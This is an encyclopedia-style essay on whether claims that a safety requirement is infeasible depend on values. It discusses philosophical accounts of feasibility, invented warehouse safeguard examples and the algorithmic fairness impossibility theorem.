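# Whether claims that a safety requirement is technically infeasible are independent of values

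## What it means to call a safety requirement infeasible

A safety requirement is a condition that a system, product or workplace must meet to prevent or limit harm. An infeasibility claim is a statement that a given agent, such as a manufacturer, an employer or a software developer, cannot meet a given safety requirement. Companies make such claims when they oppose a proposed rule or ask for an exemption from an existing one, engineers when they review a design, and regulators when they decide how strict a rule to write. "Infeasible" can mean that a physical or technical limit prevents the agent from meeting the requirement, or that meeting it would cost too much, take too long or leave too much danger in place. It is an open question in philosophy, engineering and law whether such claims are value-independent, that is, whether someone could settle them without judging what is good, acceptable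 or worthwhile.

### The parts of an infeasibility claim

Most philosophical work on feasibility concerns political proposals such as ending poverty or opening borders, but its analysis also applies to safety. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, starts from the commonsense idea that an outcome is feasible if someone's actions can bring it about. She adds that a feasibility claim needs an agent, either a person or an organised group, who has an option within some period that could produce the outcome. The period matters because what nobody can do this week may be easy next year. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they rot. A local fruit-pickers' union can manage it, but a lone picker almost certainly cannot, however hard she works.

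Lawford-Smith defines an outcome O as feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an action A that gives O some chance of occurring, or P(O | A) > 0. This test excludes very little, since even a poor safeguard has some chance of working. She therefore prefers a measure of degree, in which the feasibility of O equals P(O | A) for the best action available. Someone must still decide how high that probability has to be before the outcome counts as "feasible".

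Engineers add money and risk. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the professional body for systems engineers, counts a requirement as feasible if a project can realise it within its constraints "with acceptable risk". INCOSE's examples of constraints are cost, schedule, technical, legal, ethical and safety constraints. Taking the philosophers' parts and the engineers' parts together, a complete infeasibility claim states seven things:

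- the requirement, precisely enough for someone to test it
- the agent who must meet it
- what the speaker holds fixed, such as the product's functions or other people's behaviour
- the deadline
- the cost ceiling
- the chance of success that counts as enough
- the residual risk, meaning the risk that may remain after the safeguards are in place

Everyday claims leave out most of these. When a claim doesn't specify the agent, people easily confuse "cannot" with "will not". Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, says a common error is to call something infeasible because one thinks it unlikely to happen. He notes that Australia could invade Tuvalu, though it almost certainly will not. Lawford-Smith deals with the problem by leaving the agent's own motivation out of the assessment while counting other people's motivation as part of the agent's circumstances. On this view, a manufacturer's reluctance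 to fit a guard is no evidence that it cannot fit one, though its customers' refusal to buy a guarded machine might be.

Whether a requirement counts as infeasible depends on whose choices the speaker treats as open. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) describes a study of carbon prices in the United States, which found that the highest price businesses and consumers would tolerate was about a hundredth of the estimated social cost of carbon. The study concluded that an economically optimal price was politically infeasible. Because it was written for policymakers, it treated their decisions as free and the resistance of businesses and households as a given. If it had been written for businesses, the same data would have supported a different conclusion.

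A requirement that allows no residual risk is infeasible for almost any working machine, so calling it infeasible conveys little about the machine in question. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning, note that even a clear and precise requirement may be impossible to demonstrate with a 100% guarantee. They recommend setting a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible. INCOSE likewise tells engineers to avoid absolutes such as 100% reliability. It also warns against escape clauses such as "where possible" and "if practicable". These phrases leave the missing parts of the claim to be settled later, often by the party that has to comply.

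### Six senses of the word

People use "infeasible" to mean anything from strict impossibility to a preference about spending. The strongest sense is logical contradiction. Lawford-Smith's example is a theory that requires every citizen to receive more than the average income. A rule requiring every factory to keep its accident rate below the average for all factories is contradictory in the same way, and no invention could make it achievable. The next strongest sense is physical impossibility, as with a requirement that a loaded train travelling at speed stop in zero distance.

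"No known method" is a weaker claim, because it depends on what is known at a given date. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) distinguishes what is feasible absolutely, given the true laws of science and the resources that exist, from what is feasible relative to what people know at the time. Space flight in the early twentieth century was feasible only in the absolute sense, as is eradicating a disease for which a vaccine is possible but undiscovered. Hamlin adds that relative infeasibility can be a reason for research, so the lack of a known method is not by itself a reason to drop the goal.

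Someone who says a safety requirement cannot be met by the deadline concedes that a method exists or could exist. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese today, but she can enrol in a class today and become able to speak it later. Such a claim is incomplete without its date, and whether it is true may also depend on when the agent started.

When "infeasible" means "not at this price", it can describe two different situations. Lawford-Smith treats the absolute limit of an agent's budget, including whatever the agent could beg, steal or borrow, as a hard constraint for the time being. A firm that has reached that limit cannot pay. Far more often, a firm could pay but would have to give up something else, and Lawford-Smith insists that such an outcome can be "feasible and yet not worth trying to bring about".

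In the weakest sense, calling a requirement infeasible means that it can't be met without losing a function we want. Southwood calls the mistake of leaving out such a condition "substantive slippage". For example, people judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because they judge one without higher petrol prices infeasible. The second judgement might be correct, but it does not establish the first. In a safety dispute, the missing condition could be "without slowing the machine" or "without removing the feature that customers like best".

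The ranking is rough, and a lack of money can be a stricter limit than a deadline that a regulator is free to move. Still, nobody can ever meet a requirement that contradicts itself, whereas checking a claim about price or lost function requires knowing whose money and whose wishes it refers to.

### Where values might enter

Hamlin offers a usable test for whether a question about resources and technology is separable from values: one must be able to answer it without specifying any normative principles (principles about what is good, right or just), and the answer must hold whatever principles one later adopts. How much steel a plant can produce from a given stock of ore passes this test, but whether it can produce that much while treating its workers acceptably does not, because the answer depends on what "acceptably" means. Hamlin classes questions of the second kind under "value feasibility"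 and does not regard them as defective. They are real questions about what people can achieve, with a value as one of the constraints.

An infeasibility claim could fail Hamlin's test because of what "infeasible" means. Southwood describes a family of "cost-based" accounts on which "feasible" means achievable without undue cost, and "undue" is an evaluative term. INCOSE's phrase "acceptable risk" is also evaluative, as is the definition that Bloomfield and colleagues use, on which a feasible requirement must provide the needed function and be acceptably safe. If these definitions capture what speakers mean, anyone who calls a requirement infeasible has already passed judgement on some cost or risk.

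Values could also enter through the choice of conditions, even if the word "infeasible" is purely descriptive. Someone has to choose the budget, the deadline and the functions the system must keep. Whether the requirement can be met may be a matter of calculation only after those choices are made.

Values can enter in a third way, through how much evidence a speaker demands before asserting the claim. Lawford-Smith touches on this in the vineyard example. Two people may agree about the lone picker's speed and the size of the vineyard but disagree about whether she can bring in the grapes, because only one of them is willing to assign a probability of zero without complete certainty. The other will say that she has a tiny chance, and so that the outcome is, strictly, feasible. How much certainty to require arguably depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. The three ways are independent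 of one another, so showing that "infeasible" has a purely factual meaning would not rule out the other two.

### An invented example

Suppose a warehouse runs driverless carts, and a proposed rule would require each cart to stop whenever a person steps into its path. The warehouse owner can choose only one of three safeguards. All the figures are invented.

| Safeguard | Cost | Time to install | Failures to stop, per 100,000 incidents |
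|---|---|---|---|
| New software for the existing cameras | £40,000 | 2 months | 100 |
| Laser scanners on every cart | £300,000 | 8 months | 10 |
| Floor sensors that cut the power | £2 million | 18 months | 1 |

Whether the owner can comply depends on the limits that someone attaches to the rule.

| Cost ceiling | Deadline | Failures allowed, per 100,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 12 months | 20 | Infeasible |
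| £500,000 | 12 months | 20 | Feasible, with scanners |
| £500,000 | 6 months | 20 | Infeasible |
| £500,000 | 12 months | 5 | Infeasible |
| £3 million | 24 months | 5 | Feasible, with floor sensors |

The verdict changes three times from the top row to the bottom, though the safeguards' properties stay the same. Between the third and fourth rows, the verdict remains infeasible but the reason changes. The deadline no longer excludes the scanners, but the stricter limit on failures does. An owner who says only "we cannot comply" might mean any of the three infeasible rows.

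Now suppose that the rule allows no failures at all. None of the safeguards achieves that at any price, so the rule is infeasible in a much stronger sense, but only if the carts must keep running. The owner could comply this afternoon by parking them. The condition that the carts keep running comes from what the owner wants the warehouse to do.

The judgment can also depend on how much confidence an engineer requires from the evidence. Suppose a trial of the scanners recorded 5 failures in 50,000 incidents. Under the usual statistical model for rare events, we can be 90% confident that the true failure rate is below about 19 per 100,000, and 95% confident that it is below about 21. If the limit is 20 per 100,000, an engineer who requires 90% confidence will accept the scanners and one who requires 95% will not. The stricter engineer can reasonably say that nobody has yet shown the scanners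 to be adequate, but not that the trial has shown them to be inadequate. Calling the requirement "infeasible" can hide this difference.

### Why the word matters

Infeasibility claims get much of their force from the principle that "ought" implies "can", often credited to Immanuel Kant. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a precise version of it, on which an agent has an obligation at a given time to do only what she has the ability and opportunity to do at that time. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity. It follows that if someone cannot do a thing, she has no obligation to do it. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, accordingly observes that to call a proposal infeasible, in the yes-or-no sense, is to declare that nobody has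 a moral obligation to pursue it.

Southwood argues that an infeasible option drops out of deliberation, whereas a very costly one may stay in, since the alternatives could cost even more. If the warehouse owner says that scanners would cost £300,000, the natural reply is to ask how many injuries they would prevent and what else the money could do. If she says that she cannot meet the rule and people believe her, they don't ask these questions. A speaker who has only a cost argument therefore gains a good deal by saying that the requirement is impossible to meet, whether or not she means to mislead.

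Even if a safety requirement is infeasible, there may still be an obligation to stop the activity it covers. Many safety requirements apply only to people who carry on some activity. An owner who cannot make her carts stop reliably has no obligation to make them do so, but she may still have an obligation to take them out of use, which she can do.

An agent may also have caused her own inability to comply. Southwood imagines someone who burns a borrowed first edition of Newton's *Principia* and then cannot return it. He thinks we may still criticise her, although it would be pointless for her to deliberate about returning the book. Carey explains this by tracing the blame to an earlier time, when acting properly was feasible. An owner who turned down the scanners a year ago may truthfully say that she cannot install them by next month, but her critics may still blame her for last year's decision.

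There are three competing views on how far technical facts can settle whether a requirement is infeasible. On the factual view, feasibility is a matter of fact and does not depend on what anyone finds acceptable, so an owner who can raise £300,000 and has eight months can install the scanners, whether or not she should. On the evaluative view, "infeasible" means, at least in part, "not achievable at an acceptable cost", so assessing the owner's claim requires judging whether £300,000 is too much to ask. On the separation view, experts can report what is achievable under stated limits, much as in the table of safeguards, and leave the choice of limits to others.

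## The view that feasibility is a matter of fact

Defenders of the factual view hold that whether a safety requirement is feasible does not depend on anyone's values. Two engineers should give the same answer about whether a bridge can carry a forty-tonne lorry, even if one wants the lorry to cross and the other wants to keep it off the road. Similarly, if a company could not get the money, people and methods needed for a safeguard in time, the requirement is infeasible for that company, no matter how many lives depend on it. Philosophers have defined feasibility without mentioning value in two main ways, in terms of the chance of success and in terms of resources.

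### Succeeding if one tries

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They use a categorical test to rule out whatever conflicts with "hard" constraints such as the laws of logic and nature. A comparative test then ranks the remaining options by how likely the agent would be to succeed on trying, given "soft" constraints such as money, institutions and culture, which people can change over time. Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood had earlier proposed a yes-or-no version, on which an outcome O is feasible for an agent if

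P(O | the agent tries to bring about O) ≥ t,

where t is whatever probability counts as sufficient. This is the conditional-probability account. The condition about trying matters because, without it, anyone could make an outcome infeasible by refusing to attempt it.

*Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) defines ability in nearly the same terms. Someone has an ability if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and kept trying. The word "tend" excludes luck. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first attempt, but nobody has the ability to do it.

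Estlund's simplest example of the difference between "won't" and "can't" is his own behaviour. He will not dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he easily could. An audience that correctly predicts he will never do it has learned nothing about whether he can.

A harder case is the person who cannot bring herself to act. Estlund imagines Bill, who is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish, though he has no phobia or compulsion. Estlund concludes that Bill is able to take the rubbish to the kerb, and that the same is true of each person in a line of equally selfish people behind him, even if the line contains the whole human race. The argument also applies to an industry in which every firm finds a safeguard too unwelcome to contemplate. Universal refusal may be a sign of a real obstacle, but firms that are merely reluctant are still able to adopt the safeguard, however many of them there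 are.

Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* (2022), thinks the conditional-probability account goes wrong in extreme cases. He describes Alarice, a concert pianist with such a pathological aversion to the tune "Chopsticks" that she cannot even decide to play it. She would easily succeed if she tried, so the account counts playing it as feasible for her. Southwood disagrees, because no decision of hers could lead to her playing it. The objection has little bearing on most companies, since a board that dislikes spending money on guards is much more like Bill than like Alarice.

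### Resources and the feasibility frontier

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test leaves out limits of money, technology and institutions, which ordinary speakers take into account. He quotes Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, who said that a continental free-trade regime in Africa was not feasible for 2017 but did not mean that it would break a law of nature.

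Wiens starts instead from the production possibility frontier, the limit on the combinations of goods an economy can produce from its labour, capital and materials. He widens the inputs to include technology, institutions and motivation, and the outputs to include any social state of affairs. Applied to safety, this feasibility frontier is the set of best achievable combinations of safety, cost, time and usefulness. The three safeguards in the warehouse example form a small frontier, because the owner can reduce failures only by spending more money and waiting longer.

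In the formal model, Wiens describes each possible world at a given time by four items, ⟨r, v, c, s⟩:

- r is the stock of resources, such as money, tools, skills and political will
- v is the set of conversion processes, the ways of turning some resources into others, as when a firm spends money on training
- c is the set of causal processes, the ways in which agents use resources to bring about results
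- s is the state of affairs, such as whether the carts in a warehouse stop for people

Wiens then checks feasibility in two steps, starting from the actual stock r₀ and the actual state s₀. A new stock r is attainable if the available conversions lead to it from the present one, or r ∈ v(r₀). A target state s is feasible only if the available causal processes lead to it from the present state with some attainable stock, or, in simplified notation, s ∈ c(r, s₀). The worlds that begin from our actual resources, processes and circumstances make up what he calls the constraint set, and the frontier is its outer bound. If there is a deadline, the test is whether the target state obtains in any of those worlds by that date.

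Wiens stresses that an agent must satisfy all the demands on her resources together. Suppose fitting the laser scanners costs £300,000 and takes six weeks' work from the warehouse's only two electricians. The owner can raise the money only by accepting a rush contract that would occupy both electricians until the deadline. A consultant who checked the money and the labour separately would wrongly conclude that she can comply.

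None of this requires a judgement about what is good, and Wiens calls his analysis "void of any moral content". If a country could reach greater equality only through authoritarian government, he would say that greater equality was feasible but less desirable because it required authoritarian government. Keeping the two judgements apart lets people see which supports a conclusion. If the warehouse owner could make her carts safe only by dismissing half her staff, then on Wiens's analysis she should object to the dismissals rather than say she cannot comply.

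Wiens admits two weaknesses in the model. First, it supplies only a necessary condition, so it can show that something is infeasible but not that it is feasible. As Southwood points out, an outcome falls inside the frontier if it occurs in even one accessible world, which includes flukes such as winning a lottery. Installing the scanners could therefore fall inside the frontier for an owner who could afford them only by winning a lottery. Second, Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. He has large political reforms in mind, and an engineer can say much more about fitting a known scanner within eight months. Even if nobody knows where the frontier lies, its location could still be a matter of fact.

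### What feasibility claims are for

Southwood argues, more ambitiously, that people must be able to judge feasibility before they settle questions of value. He relies on what people use feasibility claims for rather than on ordinary usage, because competent speakers use "feasible" in both value-laden and value-free ways. He says people use these claims to determine which actions are fit for deliberation, by which he means making up one's mind by weighing reasons.

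The argument begins by distinguishing between determining which options are available and choosing among them. Someone recovering from a surfing accident may count the pleasure of surfing as a reason to take it up again and the danger as a reason not to. She would not count her ability to surf as a reason in favour, because it bears only on whether she has a decision to make.

Moral judgements and earlier decisions can also rule out an option, so Southwood has to explain how feasibility differs from them. He compares it to legal jurisdiction. Australia can pass a bad law about mopeds in Australia, but it cannot pass a valid law, good or bad, about skateboards in New Zealand. Similarly, a parent who wonders whether to abandon a screaming toddler in a supermarket is deliberating about something wicked that she could do, while someone who deliberates about an infeasible act has gone outside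 her jurisdiction, however admirable the act would be.

Southwood derives the limits of deliberation's jurisdiction from its aim, which is to settle what we will do by deciding what to do. Nobody can achieve that aim if an insurmountable obstacle prevents her from performing the act, from deciding to perform it, or from succeeding because of her decision. Southwood includes the third kind of obstacle to exclude flukes. A blindfolded player might hit the bullseye a hundred times in a row, but her decision to do so would not explain it. Whether such obstacles exist depends on the facts, not on anyone's beliefs. Rescuers may reasonably plan to save ten trapped miners they believe are alive, but if the miners are already dead, saving them is not an option.

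If feasibility is a matter of fact, someone can find out whether an action is feasible without asking whether it would be good. A progressive and a conservative who will never agree on whether the government should adopt an immigration policy can still agree that it could. Southwood thinks this is why feasibility claims are so useful where people disagree about values or are unsure of them. For the same reason, he rejects definitions of "infeasible" that refer to unacceptable cost.

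The argument shows what a feasibility claim must be like to fix the options before anyone weighs them. It does not show that people who call a safety requirement infeasible use the word that way. They may be bargaining, or summing up a judgement they have already made about cost. Southwood allows that people often use feasibility claims for other purposes, and cites engineers' claims about technical feasibility as an example. He insists only that such claims must be fit for use in deliberation.

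He also warns that people who mistakenly judge an action infeasible stop considering whether to do it, which makes the mistake especially likely to persist. A regulator who overestimates the price of laser scanners still counts them as an option and may reconsider them when the price falls. If she believes that no scanner can detect a person in time, she has no reason to follow the price. A false claim of infeasibility can therefore outlast a false claim about cost, which is a reason to examine claims of infeasibility more carefully at the start.

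Erman, in *How Should We Use ‘Moralized’ Concepts in Political Theory?*, also defends a descriptive notion of feasibility, but because it is more useful. She worries that theorists who build moral judgements into the concept will confuse ideals with empirical limits. They may then expect too much of political action, or trim their ideals to fit the status quo. With a descriptive notion, people can compare how things are with how they ought to be. Erman adds that theorists must keep looking for values hidden in supposedly neutral concepts. She is recommending a way to use the word, and a speaker who means "too expensive" by "infeasible" could agree that the descriptive notion has these advantages without having used the word that way.

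### A proof of impossibility

Mathematics provides the clearest cases for the factual view, because a valid proof holds whatever anyone values. A well-known example concerns COMPAS, an algorithm that some American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Lippert-Rasmussen explains in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that critics called it unfair because it had a higher false positive rate for black offenders than for white ones, meaning that among people who did not reoffend, it had wrongly predicted reoffending more often if they were black. Others replied that fairness requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group.

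The two sides relied on different criteria, which Green (2021) defines in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Separation requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Sufficiency requires that a prediction mean the same thing for members of every group. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually reoffend. When base rates differ between groups, no tool that makes mistakes can satisfy both criteria.

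In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, of whom 400 in A and 200 in B will reoffend. A tool flags some people as likely to reoffend. Its designer tries two ways of treating group A and keeps the results for group B the same.

| | Group B | Group A, with error rates matched to B | Group A, with meaning matched to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 120 (60%) | 240 (80%) | 360 (60%) |
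| Unflagged people who reoffend | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

If the designer makes the error rates equal across the two groups, separation holds, but a flagged person has an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in group B. If she instead makes the chance that a flagged person reoffends equal across the groups, sufficiency holds, but the tool wrongly flags 40% of the people in group A who would not have reoffended, compared with 10% in group B.

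No cleverer design would help. By the rules of probability,

odds of reoffending if flagged = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × odds of reoffending in the group.

In group B the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 10%, a ratio of 6. The group's odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, so a flagged person's odds are 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is a 60% chance. Separation requires the ratio to be 6 in group A as well. That group's odds are 400 to 600, so a flagged person's odds are 4, which is an 80% chance. When the ratio is the same and the base rates differ, the chances for flagged people must differ too. The same reasoning applies to unflagged people, and the only exceptions are tools that are always right or always wrong.

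Anyone can check this arithmetic without a theory of fairness, and someone who cared nothing for equality would get the same answer. The result therefore passes Hamlin's test for separating a question from values. It also establishes infeasibility in the strongest sense, since it would be a logical contradiction for a tool to meet both criteria under these conditions.

### What the theorem does not rule out

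The theorem applies to the exact versions of the two criteria, but a designer might accept weaker ones. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* relaxes both criteria and determines which combinations are achievable. In some scenarios it finds a continuous trade-off, which economists would call a feasibility frontier. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) describe Spanning, a weaker form of sufficiency that is compatible with separation in nontrivial cases.

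Stewart, Eva and colleagues, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (2024), prove that another proposed weakening, Base Rate Tracking, still conflicts with separation in all but trivial cases. Base Rate Tracking requires roughly that average scores differ between groups only as much as the base rates do, and it is strictly weaker than calibration, a standard version of sufficiency. Mathematics can show which weaker criteria are compatible, but not whether a tool that meets one of them is fair enough, and Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, observes that the word "fair" has no precise meaning.

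People can also change the base rates. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, accepts the theorem but argues that meeting both fairness criteria may be feasible over time. He calls this "diachronic" feasibility, as opposed to feasibility here and now. No law of logic or nature keeps reoffending more common in one group than in another. Unequal base rates result from social conditions, which are soft constraints, and he argues that collective efforts could remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions. In the invented example, if better housing and work brought group A's reoffending rate down to 20%, a tool with the same error rates for both groups would satisfy both criteria. Sahlgren is only cautiously optimistic, and he thinks equal base rates are easier to reach in a restricted local setting than across a whole society.

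Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, agree that feasibility matters here, if only because the theorem can stop developers from pursuing goals that cannot coexist. But they doubt that Sahlgren's argument settles much. People can meet almost any ideal if they shrink the domain enough, and a society might do better with a widely used tool that fails one criterion than with a local tool that meets both. They also think "later" is too vague, since it covers both next year's data and the distant future. They ask when unequal base rates matter, and suggest that a difference between men and women may matter where one between people with different shoe sizes does not. They hold that only normative analysis of the particular case can answer such questions.

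They are equally wary of treating soft constraints as fixed. Because computing develops so fast, limits on computing power are typically soft, even though they look hard. People once thought it infeasible, or even impossible, to abolish slavery or give women the vote.

The exchange supports the factual view about the theorem and shows how little the theorem covers. A developer overstates the result if she says that mathematicians have proved fair prediction impossible. She can say, as a matter of fact, that no error-prone tool will meet both criteria exactly for this population while its base rates differ. Someone still has to decide whether to insist on both criteria and whether to leave the base rates as they are.

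### Who sets "probably", and which resources count

Few claims that a safety requirement is infeasible rest on a proof. Most concern what an agent would probably achieve with the resources available to her, and both "probably" and "available" pose problems for the view that feasibility is a matter of fact.

Suppose engineers agree that the warehouse owner, if she tries, has a 70% chance of getting the scanners to work within eight months. The requirement is feasible if t, the probability that counts as sufficient, is 50%, and infeasible if t is 90%. Facts about the scanners don't settle which figure to use. If t is barely above zero, the lottery and blindfolded darts examples again count as feasible. Southwood sets the threshold at whatever makes an action fit for deliberation, but he gives no number and allows that it may vary with the stakes. The stakes include how bad it would be to fail,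 which is a question of value.

It is also unclear what counts as trying. Estlund's definition refers to someone who does not give up, but a firm that spent all its revenue on a safeguard for twenty years could do many things that it could not do in one year on an ordinary budget. Wiens's model handles this better because it includes dates and resources, but then we have to decide which resources belong in the stock. On Wiens's definitions, a safeguard is feasible even if the firm could buy it only by selling its head office, although its directors would not normally call that feasible.

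Defenders of the factual view disagree most sharply about motivation. Wiens counts limits on what people can be motivated to do as resource limits. One of his examples is Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said that India could not feasibly do more about climate change than reduce emissions voluntarily, because doing more would hurt its growth. Wiens treats the government's reluctance to give up growth as a feasibility constraint. Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, maintains that justice may require things people cannot bring themselves to do, since a lack of motivation does not make people unable to do them. On his view, India's reluctance would not by itself make stronger action infeasible.

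Their reasons for choosing a definition aren't purely factual either. Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own motivation partly because she does not want a lack of motivation to excuse people morally, and Wiens objects that this is a moral reason for defining a supposedly non-moral concept in a particular way. Wiens avoids this objection by appealing to ordinary usage, but Southwood notes that ordinary usage also supports value-laden meanings.

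A defender can reply that choosing a standard is different from applying it. A police officer doesn't use her values when she measures a car at 42 miles per hour, even though legislators used theirs to set the limit at 30. Similarly, once someone has specified the threshold, the deadline and the resources, whether the owner can comply is a matter of fact, and an expert can give a conditional answer, such as "with £300,000 and eight months, she has a 70% chance". This reply works for claims that state their conditions. But if the owner says only that she "cannot" fit the scanners, and her critics know she could sell a second warehouse to pay for them, they may all agree on every figure and still disagree about whether her claim is true.

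## The view that "infeasible" means "not at an acceptable cost"

Defenders of the evaluative view can explain how the warehouse owner and her critics can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether she can comply. The two sides disagree about whether selling a warehouse is too much to ask, which prices and dates can't settle.

The best argument for the view is that people could hardly ever call a safety requirement infeasible if cost did not count. A railway company could prevent collisions between its trains by running one at a time, and a town could prevent road deaths by closing its roads. Yet people commonly say that it is infeasible to remove all risk from railways and roads, and their listeners don't correct them. On the evaluative view the speakers are right, because nobody should have to accept losing the railway or the roads.

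A defender of the factual view can reply that the speakers have left out a condition, such as "while running the usual timetable". Both sides then agree that everyday claims of infeasibility depend on an unstated condition. They disagree about whether that condition is part of the meaning of "infeasible", so that every such claim includes a judgment about cost, or comes from the situation in which someone uses the word.

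### Which costs count

Southwood divides cost-based accounts of feasibility into objective and subjective versions. On an objective account, a cost is something that really is bad, either morally or for the agent's own interests, and it is undue if it is disproportionate or unreasonable. On a subjective account, an action has an undue cost if it conflicts with the agent's own fundamental values and convictions. He attributes the objective version to the political philosophers Juha Räikkä and Allen Buchanan, and the subjective version to the political philosopher David Miller.

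In *The Feasibility Condition in Political Theory* (1998), Räikkä counts the "necessary moral costs of changeover", the moral costs of getting from the present arrangement to the proposed one, when judging whether a proposal is feasible. Guillery explains in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy* that, for Räikkä, a proposal is feasible if people could implement it successfully, and an implementation that does too much wrong along the way is not successful.

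Suppose the only way to show by next month that the carts stop reliably is to drive them at workers who have not agreed to take part in a trial. The owner has the carts, the workers and the time. On Räikkä's account, she could still truthfully say that meeting the deadline is infeasible, because she could meet it only by doing something seriously wrong. But Räikkä does not treat every obstacle as a cost. Lawford-Smith notes that he thinks a theory can meet the feasibility condition even if nobody has the political will to carry it out.

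Buchanan gives the evaluative view less support than Southwood's classification suggests. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he says a good ideal theory must be feasible (compatible with human psychology, the laws of nature and the available resources), accessible (reachable by a practicable route from where we are) and morally accessible (reachable without unacceptable moral costs). Only the third condition requires a verdict on moral costs, and Buchanan names it separately from feasibility. An engineer using his terms could report that a safeguard is feasible but that nobody could install it without doing wrong.

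On Miller's subjective version, whether a requirement is feasible can depend on the values of those who must comply, but an inspector can assess this without making a value judgement of her own. Suppose a rule requires every school to post armed guards, and a Quaker school has enough money to hire them. Compliance would still be infeasible for the school because hiring guards would violate its pacifist convictions. An inspector could establish this by finding out what the school's governors believe, without deciding whether pacifism is right.

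The subjective version is also very lenient. If a firm's directors sincerely believed that nothing should come before profit, almost any expensive safeguard would count as infeasible for them.

Guillery relies on a similar distinction, between the moral costs people believe a plan has and those it actually has. People who think a plan is wrong may refuse to help with it, so their beliefs can limit what anyone achieves. If the warehouse's only two electricians thought the owner would use the scanners to spy on staff, they might refuse to install them, and their refusal would be an obstacle even if they were mistaken. A defender of the factual view can accept all this. Räikkä needs the stronger claim that actual moral costs can make something infeasible even when they don't stop anyone from doing it.

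Hamlin includes values in feasibility but does not define feasibility as acceptable cost. His category of value feasibility covers three kinds of limit. The first is a conflict between values, as when a hospital wants to give patients complete privacy and also to watch them constantly in case they fall. The second is a shortage of resources, as when a hospital could respect both privacy and safety reasonably well with more nurses but cannot pay for them. The third is that a value may rule out an otherwise achievable outcome. Hamlin's example is that treating animals properly prevents people from producing some things they could produce if animals were mere resources. Some drug safety data might be among those things.

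Hamlin treats resource feasibility and value feasibility as parts of one complex concept. To the objection that a conflict between values is a conceptual matter and has nothing to do with feasibility, he replies that if it makes sense to ask which physical states people can bring about, it makes equal sense to ask which combinations of values they can realise. Someone who says only that a requirement is "infeasible" may therefore mean either kind. Her listeners need to know which, because an engineer who knows nothing about her values can check only the claim about resources.

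### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call a term "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone cruel, for example, describes how she treats others and condemns it. "Thin" terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate without describing much. Bernard Williams popularized the idea in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Some philosophers think we can split a thick term into a neutral description and a separate verdict. Others think we can't, because someone who didn't see what was bad about cruelty couldn't reliably tell which new acts were cruel. If "feasible" were a thick term that we couldn't split, engineers couldn't report whether a requirement was feasible and leave the evaluation to somebody else.

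Some basic safety terms do seem to be thick. Niklas Möller argues in *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009) that "risk" and "safety" are thick concepts. Sven Ove Hansson, who has worked with Möller on the concept of safety, also holds that risk combines facts with values. A risk involves the possibility of an unwanted event. How likely the event is may be a matter of fact, but whether and how much people want to avoid it depends on their values.

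In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Anna Alexandrova defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical hypothesis about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Unemployment reduces well-being" is a mixed claim if researchers cannot define well-being without some view of what makes a life go well. Alexandrova thinks scientists can keep making such claims, and that the claims can be objective if researchers state the values involved and open them to scrutiny, including by the people affected.

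The claim "No available scanner will make the carts safe at a reasonable cost" has the same structure. It could be true or false, and trials and price lists could provide evidence for or against it, but testing it requires first deciding what counts as safe and what cost is reasonable. If Alexandrova is right, containing a value judgement does not make an infeasibility claim a mere matter of opinion.

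It is more doubtful that "feasible" is itself thick. It sounds odd to say that an act was cruel but in no way bad, but not to say that poisoning a reservoir is feasible, or that a safeguard is feasible but unacceptably expensive. If "feasible" meant "achievable at an acceptable cost", the remark about the reservoir would be false and the remark about the safeguard would be a contradiction.

The value judgement in an infeasibility claim may come from the requirement instead. Suppose a rule requires the carts to be "safe". If Möller is right, anyone who calls that rule infeasible relies on an evaluative standard, even if "infeasible" is purely descriptive. If the rule lets the carts fail to stop in 20 of every 100,000 incidents, someone can call it infeasible without deciding whether that failure rate is safe enough.

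### What "can" leaves unsaid

Defenders of the evaluative view can also draw on linguistics. Angelika Kratzer argued in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977) that "can" has a single core meaning, which speakers complete with a set of facts that they hold fixed. If F is that set, then in the simplest version of her account

"p can happen" is true in view of F if and only if p is consistent with F.

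Speakers sometimes indicate F with a phrase such as "in view of our budget", but more often they leave listeners to work it out from context.

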